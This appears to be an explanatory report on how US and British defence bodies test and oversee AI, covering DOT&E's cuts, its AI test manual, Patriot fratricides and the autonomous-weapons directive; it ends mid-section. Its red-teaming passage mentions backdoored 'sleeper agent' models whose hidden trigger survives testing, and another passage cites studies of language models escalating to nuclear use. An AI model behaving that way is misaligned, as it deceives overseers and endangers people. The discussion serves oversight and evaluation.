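# Defence agencies as evaluators and regulators of AI risk

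## What it means for a defence agency to evaluate AI risk

Defence ministries and armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI), write rules for its use and sometimes test it for danger. Armies have long tested vehicles and missiles before depending on them, and since the 1980s American law has required an independent office to oversee the last stage of those trials. AI has widened the task to include products that the military did not order. Private companies develop the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and sell them to the public. Some of these models can help a user break into computers, so the US government has begun to ask a military intelligence agency to assess them.

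Should a defence agency measure the risks of AI, and should it have the power to impose binding rules on those who make or use it? The evidence comes from the agencies that have tried, most of them American and one British.

Here, a defence agency is any body inside a defence ministry or the armed forces, or one that does defence work under another ministry, such as the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

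### Adopter, evaluator, regulator

An agency can play three roles towards AI, and a single agency may play more than one.

An adopter uses AI, and the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is a clear example. According to its *Organization* page, CDAO's mission is to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where all military, civilian and contract staff can use generative AI tools on sensitive but unclassified material.

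An evaluator measures what an AI system can do and how it goes wrong. The US Commerce Department has a civilian centre for this work, CAISI. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, June 2026) reported new agreements under which CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. The companies take part voluntarily, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

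A regulator sets conditions that others must meet. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both evaluates and regulates car safety, which the Associated Press compared with AI safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The agency evaluates cars by running them into walls with dummies inside, then analysing and publishing the data. It then regulates by prescribing national safety standards for vehicles.

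The line between evaluating and regulating is harder to draw with AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, has the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models have passed a classified threshold of hacking ability, but it expressly creates no licensing requirement. Formally, the NSA is only evaluating, but an evaluator's findings have practical consequences once someone with power acts on them, for instance when a ministry restricts exports or a large customer stops buying. An agency that adopts AI can also bind companies without a regulatory statute, because suppliers must accept its terms to win the contract.

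### The military's own AI, and AI on general sale

The phrase "AI risk" covers two quite different objects of evaluation.

One subject of evaluation is the AI that the military itself uses. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes how similar software might work. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts, then presents a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of harm to civilians. An officer picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The system may misjudge the situation because an enemy fed it spoofed sensor data, or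 it may understate the harm to civilians. The officer may also approve a poor recommendation because there is no time to check it. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the system works when officers and analysts use it, and how it fails.

The other thing to evaluate is AI that companies sell to everyone, which an enemy or a criminal could misuse. Such a system can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user asks, because the user is the threat. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page about it from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The usual measure is "uplift", or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift is open for comment at NIST until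 February 2027.

An agency equipped to test military AI systems may be poorly equipped to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, and vice versa. A military test office has soldiers, firing ranges and access to secret weapons, and its staff know how tired people respond to confusing displays. None of this helps it find out whether a chatbot could guide an amateur through growing a pathogen, which would require biologists and a good idea of what the amateur could already have found in a library. Expert hackers, meanwhile, can establish that a model finds flaws in banking software without learning whether a targeting officer will trust the model when it is wrong.

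The evaluator also needs independence from different people depending on which AI it is evaluating. Officials who want a system in service put pressure on evaluations of the military's own AI. For AI on general sale, the companies apply the pressure, and people inside the agency may too if the agency would like to use the dangerous ability itself.

A single product can be both a military tool and a possible means of crime. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, is reportedly part of Maven. A test of how well Claude writes malicious code would not show whether it ranks targets correctly, and a good record in Maven would not show what a criminal could do with it.

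### How the testing works

The military's formal process for finding out whether a system works is called test and evaluation. Engineers do one part of it, developmental testing, while they are still building the system. They check components against the specification, often in a laboratory or simulation, and fix the problems they find while the system is still easy to change.

Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether an item is effective and suitable for typical military users. A simulation or a review of documents does not count on its own. According to the summary of a companion section in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Section 139 also bars the director in charge of operational testing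 from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice, so the director never has to judge a design that the office helped to shape.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. The team might feed false data to a targeting system or try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the team can only try attacks it thinks of. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research on "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. This hidden behaviour can survive red-teaming.

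A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. It is easy to repeat and allows comparison between models and over time, but a score describes a model in only one setup. Several studies placed unmodified language models in simulated national security crises and found that they escalated unpredictably, often to nuclear use. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, by Panter and a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports a counter-study in which plain instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation. This is a fair objection to reading the earlier results as a forecast, but if one added line can change the behaviour so much, a reassuring score may be just as fragile.

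Evaluators can classify any of this testing, which keeps the tasks, the results or the pass mark from the public. They usually do so because the information would help an enemy, for example by revealing an unrepaired flaw in a common program or a detail of weapon design. Outside scientists then cannot repeat the test or dispute the pass mark. The NSA's benchmarks under the June 2026 order are classified, though assessments may be shared with developers "as appropriate". CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations.

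### Whom the agencies answer to

The Pentagon currently has two names, the Department of Defense and the Department of War. On 5 September 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14347, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), published in the Federal Register. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) describes "Department of War" as a "secondary title" for use in correspondence, public statements, ceremonies and documents that are not statutes. A formal change needs an act of Congress, as Vincent notes. The same official is therefore called the Secretary of Defense in statutes and the Secretary of War in recent presidential orders. Another order, in September 2026, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and two of the bodies below changed their names that autumn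 as a result.

Three of the six bodies that matter most sit inside the Pentagon. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the independent test office, whose staff the Pentagon cut heavily in 2025. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and may give the secretary views without anyone else's approval. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The CDAO, now officially the Super Intelligence Office, has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering since August 2025. The department moved it there to accelerate its "AI transformation", according to a CDAO notice (2025). By statute, DOT&E must be independent of the under secretary who now oversees the CDAO, the Pentagon's lead adopter of AI. The NSA, which collects foreign communications and protects classified government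 networks, reports to the Secretary of Defense, who acts "through the Director of NSA" in the June 2026 order.

The other three belong to civilian ministries. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, answers to the Secretary of Energy. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, answers to ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

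CAISI formally answers to the Secretary of Commerce through NIST, but its position is somewhat unsettled. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign of the administration's preference for innovation. In late 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start reporting to White House staff. A month later the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, said the centre was informally reporting to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head then, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

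### Why defence bodies assess themselves

When the AI is the military's own, the evaluator is usually another part of the same ministry. One reason is the chain of command. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of a memorandum on AI in national security, traces accountability from the public through the president to the soldier, with "commanders, directors, and agency heads" responsible at each level. A commander who will answer for a system's failures has a strong claim to decide whether it is ready. A realistic trial also needs troops, equipment and secret data, which few outsiders can obtain. The ministry is also a customer and has to guard against sellers' exaggerations. Panter argues that the Pentagon needs its own independent, in-house technical evaluation team to check vendors' claims.

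A department that assesses its own systems can still have different people build and approve them. The rules on DOT&E and on contractors are meant to keep those jobs separate within the department, but they do not bring in anyone from outside it.

Civilian law seldom does so either, because it commonly excludes military use. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the law as it stood after the amendments of July 2026, with the exclusion still in place.

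The lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's preamble, as issued by the Council of the EU. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties. The lawmakers also considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military matters, including lethal force.

The exclusion depends more on how a system is used than on how it was designed. Anyone who later uses an army's system for policing or relief operations must make it comply with the Act. A developer that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must also comply. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian product for defence. Together, these rules keep AI on general sale largely within civilian law and put the military's own AI outside it, even where the software is identical. The boundary is not always clear in practice. A commentary on Verfassungsblog,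 a constitutional law site, points out how hard it is to tell national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it does not.

Where no such law applies, a ministry's own rules determine which systems get scrutiny, and those rules can leave some systems out. The main American policy on lethal autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not the software that recommends targets to a human commander.

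## The Pentagon's independent test office and AI-enabled weapons

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals exposed how poorly the armed services tested their own purchases. Soldiers in Vietnam had gone into combat with M16 rifles that malfunctioned, and the Sergeant York, an army anti-aircraft gun, had failed its tests. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). In 1986 Congress also put it in charge of live-fire testing, which uses real munitions to find out how lethal a weapon is and how well a vehicle protects its crew. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Military Times.

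DOT&E mostly supervises operational trials, which each service's own test agency carries out. Under section 139, as published on GovInfo, the director sets the policies for those trials and is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on them. DOT&E also keeps an oversight list of programmes that are expensive, important in combat or of special interest to Congress, and it must approve their test plans. In the year to September 2025, it approved 87 test plans and rejected one, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Many approvals came with conditions, such as adding tests in arctic or tropical climates.

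The office has most influence just before mass production. Under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 4171*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond a low initial rate of production until its initial operational test is complete. The statute requires the test to take place, but a bad result does not by itself stop production. The director cannot veto the secretary's decision or order a manufacturer to fix a fault. But DOT&E reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, so the committees that fund the weapon can see when a secretary ignores a bad result.

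DOT&E often finds that systems fall short. In fiscal 2025 it judged only 4 of 11 fully effective in operation and only 3 of 13 suitable, a rating that depends on reliability, safety and training. Over the previous nine years the shares were 53% and 48%, but a dozen systems a year is too few to establish a trend.

### The manual for AI-enabled systems

Engineers write the decision rules in ordinary weapon software by hand, whereas an AI model learns its rules from training data. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models. In December 2024, DOT&E issued the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Pentagon acquires, including those on fast-track purchasing routes. Autonomous weapons must also go through a separate policy review.

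The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. It covers a drone's target recogniser but not a chatbot that drafts plans for a staff officer, which the Pentagon tests by other means. Much of the AI that the Pentagon has adopted since the manual was issued, including the generative tools on GenAI.mil, falls outside the department's most detailed rules for testing AI.

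The programme manager, who is in charge of acquiring the system, plans the tests with a team that must include AI specialists. The team helps to choose the performance measures and works out what computers and data the tests will need. The service's operational test agency then writes the plan for field trials, while other testers plan the live-fire tests. For AI, these include attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its data or feeding it inputs designed to fool it. DOT&E reviews and approves the plans only if the programme is on its oversight list.

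The developer trains the model on one set of data and tunes it on another. Developers and testers share a third set so that they score the finished model the same way. Testers keep a fourth, independent set secret from the developer. It must contain no examples from the other three, and it should include misleading inputs and conditions the model has not encountered. If developers could see these examples, they could tune the model to pass, and a good score would be weak evidence of how it would perform in combat. The secret set should also grow over time.

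Testers first score the model with ordinary machine-learning statistics. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right, precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. These can differ sharply. If 100 of 1,000 images contain a tank and a model flags 90 images, 81 of them correctly, its accuracy is 97.2% and its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 81% because it missed 19 tanks. A model that never flagged anything would find no tanks but still be 90% accurate.

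Testers must then evaluate the model inside the complete system, with the people who will use it. They check whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time to prevent harm. A model with excellent scores could fail at this stage if its operators relied on its incorrect outputs. Testers also record accidents, response times and security weaknesses, and assess the system against the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

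Testers decide how much testing a system needs by making two assessments, one that sets the level of testing according to risk and one that considers the risks to the mission. Together these should describe, and where possible quantify, the danger to users, the programme and military operations. The manual has no scale of risk levels and no maximum failure rate. Each programme sets its own required performance, so two services could accept quite different error rates for similar systems.

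The programme manager must decide in advance which events will trigger new tests after a system enters service, and a new version of the AI model does not automatically require a full retest. Test plans must state how often the developer will retrain the model and what testing follows. Testers also watch for "data drift", a change in the incoming data that makes the model less reliable, and support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer also needs attention, because it can change the model's behaviour even without retraining.

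These are sound procedures, but they leave the programme to decide how much evidence is enough. That question has a partly mathematical answer.

### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be about 4.9%, so a tester who sees 300 such runs can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

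If a system completes n runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At ten live runs a day, a team would need a month to complete the 300 clean runs for a 1% bound and ten months to complete the 3,000 for a 0.1% bound. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would then need roughly 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%.

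The rule also holds only if the runs resemble real use. Three hundred flights over one desert range in one dry week provide little evidence about snow, smoke or an enemy trying to deceive the sensor. Simulation can supply many more runs, but their value depends on the simulator's accuracy. DOT&E rejected only one test plan and one broader test strategy in fiscal 2025, and both lacked the resources to check that their simulations matched reality.

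Updating the model undermines this evidence. Suppose a drone's target recogniser has completed 3,000 clean runs and its developer then retrains it on new images. Those runs were done with the old model, and the new one, taken alone, has none. After 60 clean runs with the new version, the bound is 5%, compared with 0.1% for the old one. A developer who released a new version every month would need 36,000 clean runs a year to keep the bound at 0.1%.

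Testers can save some of this work if they can show how little the update changed. One technique the manual recommends is differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. If testers feed 3,000 fresh recordings to the old and new recognisers and the two agree every time, the rate of disagreement is below about 0.1%. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two disagree, so its total failure rate is below about 0.2%, the sum of the old bound and the bound on disagreement. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90% rather than 95%, since either bound could be wrong. The method takes little labour because testers don't have to work out the right answer for each recording.

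Replaying recordings through the old and new versions of a model has limited use, because developers usually update a model to change some of its answers, and people must then examine each disagreement. Recordings also cannot show how an operator will respond to the new version, or how the drone's movements will change what its camera sees next. Each significant update therefore requires some live testing, and someone with the time and skill to judge how much.

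### What DOT&E reports about AI

DOT&E has been saying for some time that the Pentagon lacks the means to test AI-enabled weapons well. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, it warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). The office hoped that its new manuals would help but said that testers needed more resources. It also described working with specialists in autonomous vessels to identify the test facilities needed.

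The fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, lists more gaps. DOT&E asked for a realistic simulated range where developers and testers could try autonomous systems with their actual hardware and software. It also wanted test areas where several unmanned systems could operate together safely on dedicated radio frequencies, and equipment to imitate enemy systems that use AI. It said the workforce needs people who understand software integration and data analysis to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and that cyber test teams need more expertise in AI-based attack and defence.

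These requests come from an office that wants better test facilities. They suggest that the services cannot yet carry out parts of the December 2024 manual as written, but they do not show that any particular AI weapon is unsafe.

The office has promised to overhaul its policies and manuals to fit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan for faster purchasing. It wants testers to use data from every stage of a system's life, including the manufacturer's own tests, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This could help with AI systems, which need testing early and again after every update. But it also brings the independent testers closer to the people whose work they judge. Its success will depend on whether testers still keep their own secret data and run their own trials.

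### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shed most of its staff, keeping at most 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days. He wrote in the memo, reported by Military Times, that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also replaced the acting director with Carroll Quade, the navy's deputy for test and evaluation. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries for about a hundred officials would be only a small part of that, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and the office's other activities.

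Accounts of the cut differ because some report authorised posts (the positions an office may fill) and others report staff in post (the people who work there).

| What the source counts | Before the order | Under the order | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, Military Times (2026) | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian posts by unit, added up from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) | 89 | 30 | 45 |
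| Civilian and military staff in post, Military Times | 94 | 46 (planned) | not given |

The cut is 76% in the first row and about half in the last. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also labels its table as authorised posts, and the gap between 126 and 89 may reflect vacancies. In every count, the office was much smaller afterwards and recovered only partly, to 45 civilian posts.

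The office's workload fell by less than its staff. GAO found that the oversight list shrank by about a third, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 over the previous four years. Dividing the list by authorised civilian posts gives about two programmes per post before the order and almost four afterwards, even with 45 posts. The load on each programme officer is higher, since some posts are administrative. Some programmes left the list for reasons other than the cuts, having finished testing, merged or lost their funding. DOT&E also decided that some no longer needed its attention.

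DOT&E's coverage is thinnest on the Pentagon's "middle tier" purchasing route, which lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to watch more of these programmes. By February 2026 its list included 15 of about 110, according to Military Times. The services must still follow the manual for AI systems on this route, but without DOT&E's approval unless the system is on the list. Programme officers told the auditors that the services might use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Speed also seems to limit DOT&E's evaluations. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data for a full verdict.

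### What the auditors found

GAO published its audit on 30 June 2026, after six months of reviewing records and interviewing officials. Programme officers said they had taken on extra programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and were particularly short of expertise in electronic warfare. They lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. Reductions in secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. GAO concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee testing and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had grown.

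GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault DOT&E would otherwise have caught. Much of its evidence also comes from the remaining programme officers, who have an interest in more staff. But the lack of a known failure is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because new weapons take years to reach the field and a smaller test office would find fewer faults even if more existed.

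The reorganisation had particular consequences for AI. It abolished the directorate that dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Two new units, for cyber and space, grew faster than most of the rest of the office. In August 2025 another Pentagon test body checked how well the department's online office software resisted hacking, and DOT&E was too short of staff to observe the test. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general in dealings with the services, which is the kind of standing a tester needs when asking a service to delay an AI weapon.

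In November 2025 Hegseth said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops are also in danger while they wait for a new weapon, and longer tests extend the wait. An AI system that enters service quickly can also gather varied data that a test range cannot supply. The argument for speed is strongest for cheap equipment that the services can easily withdraw or correct, and weaker for a targeting system whose errors kill people or whose faults appear only when an enemy tries to exploit them.

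Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, also Democrats, asked Hegseth in August 2026 for the analysis behind the reorganisation and the claimed savings. Congress had already directed DOT&E to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, on how the changes affected testing. The office had not reported by May 2026. It was studying its own workload when the audit appeared.

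Some critics suspect that the cuts to the test office are connected to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the test office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. He expects Golden Dome's space-based interceptors to do badly in realistic tests. The suspicion has some basis, because section 4171 requires operational testing of each element of the ballistic missile defence system before production can rise. But Murphy inferred a motive from the timing and produced no document linking the two decisions.

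### The annual reports leave public view

Section 139 requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. The public could also read these reports for decades, until the new director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of them to a secure network on 30 July 2026. Readers now need a military access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

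The Pentagon said it removed old weapon test reports from public view because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, since language models are good at collecting details from thousands of pages. But hostile intelligence services had up to 25 years to copy the old reports, so restricting them now mainly affects journalists, outside researchers and voters. The case for controlling future reports is stronger, and Congress has already balanced secrecy with public access by allowing a classified report alongside a public one.

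Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that the change breaks the law. The unclassified report must carry no restrictions on distribution, and a separate 2011 statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Officials also briefly took the reports off the website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

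POGO (2026), Williams's group, found on 17 August that the removed files were still available on the same website through direct links. It published its own copies at the end of the month. The Pentagon does not appear to have restored the public page since.

### Changes before Congress

Lawmakers have begun to respond to the cuts. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The House's fiscal 2027 bill has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the contents list on BillSponsor.

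A Senate proposal for the same year would affect AI weapons more directly. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Pentagon set up a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own authority to test and buy them. Its commander would become the main operational test authority for them, according to PolicyRisk's *S4784*. The services' test agencies already belong to the organisations that use the weapons, but the bill would go further by putting one commander in charge of testing, using and sometimes buying the same systems, at a time when DOT&E has fewer people to check the results. In late November 2026 the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

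## The American review of autonomous weapons

DOT&E examines weapons late in their development. For some weapons that choose their own targets, the Pentagon adds a review by senior officials, who must approve the weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. Before the Pentagon set up this review, automated targeting had killed three allied airmen in Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

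Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them largely by how they fly, and recommends what to shoot. In automatic mode, it can also fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, near the Kuwaiti border, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an unidentified object heading towards them. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

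The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were much too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his F/A-18 jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of its first policy on autonomous weapons, later wrote that the officer in charge had ordered a battery to ready its launchers but had not ordered it to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode and fired anyway.

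In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But its crews used a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attack, and their trainers had taught them to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so the batteries had possibly millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The board recommended more operator control and better identification of aircraft.

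Even a very low error rate is dangerous with that much friendly traffic. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about three million error-free observations to show that the error rate was below one in a million, which is more than any live trial could supply.

Testing before the war had nevertheless exposed the main weaknesses. The board noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, wrote that the system had misclassified objects in operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not include the warnings.

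### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no new edition had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. The latest known text is still the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

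The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

This definition does not depend on machine learning. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from a Washington think tank, cites the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. The Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radar signals that match its library of enemy equipment, and attacks the source.

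The directive permits such weapons, provided that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person approving each shot. In 2021 the colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements misread the policy, saying that a human had to authorise each engagement, when the directive exempted some of the systems he was working on from senior review.

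The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Some weapons it does cover must meet its standards for testing and human judgement but can skip the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest group with this exemption. It also covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects rather than people, and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act against equipment.

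Patriot appears to fall within this exemption when it defends a base, because its crew can intervene and it fires at missiles and aircraft. The exemption is practical, since an operator may not have time to approve each interception in a mass attack. But it means senior reviewers would probably not examine the type of system whose errors killed the three airmen.

### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research under secretary. A working group that includes lawyers, DOT&E and the CDAO supports them. Everyone involved works for the Pentagon, and the research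 under secretary also oversees its adoption of AI.

| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual displays, tactics and training |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the likelihood and the consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, use and surroundings |
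| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

### A loitering munition under review

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose the US Army wants one that searches a ten-kilometre square for enemy tanks, using a camera and an AI model, and can attack without radio contact.

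The army must first classify the weapon. If an operator marks one tank on a screen and the drone follows it, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it may attack any tank it finds, it is autonomous. Some cases fall between the two. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

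The classification also depends on what the army intends to do with the drone. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The army could therefore buy such a drone as a semi-autonomous weapon and avoid the review. A commander who later wanted to let it choose targets would need the senior officials' approval. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on the service to classify its own weapon honestly. A service or another Pentagon body must ask before the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review.

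If the army intends the drone to choose its target, it can build early prototypes without approval. The first round of review comes after the preliminary design review, or at an equivalent milestone for the largest programmes. By then the army must have worked out how people will exercise judgement. Nobody will see the tank before the drone hits it, so the commander must judge in advance whether the square contains buses or tractors that the drone could mistake for tanks, and how long that judgement will remain valid.

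The drone must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get new instructions from the operator. If an enemy jams the radio, the drone cannot get instructions, so engineers must design it to end the attack by itself.

In the second round, officials need test results rather than plans. Testers would have to try the drone against decoys, smoke and jamming, and show that trained soldiers understand its display and can switch it off. The testing must be proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "acceptable levels" of risk and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. The three officials therefore decide in each case how many wrong targets are acceptable.

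An approval lasts until the weapon changes substantially. Retraining the drone on winter images might not require a new review, but adding trucks to its target list or sending it into a city probably would. CSIS had warned that repeating the review after every retraining could become an insurmountable barrier. It suggested that officials approve the retraining process and list in advance which new features would need another review. The 2023 edition lists the kinds of change that matter, such as new algorithms, missions or targets, but leaves officials to decide how much change is "substantial".

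### How a waiver works

Any of the four officials involved in the two rounds may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, calls this a significant loophole carried over from the 2012 edition.

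The waiver covers only the senior review. The army would still have to test the drone, complete a legal review and design it to allow human judgement. But the three officials would not check this work, so the army, which wants the weapon, would be the main judge of whether it is ready.

### What is known of the record

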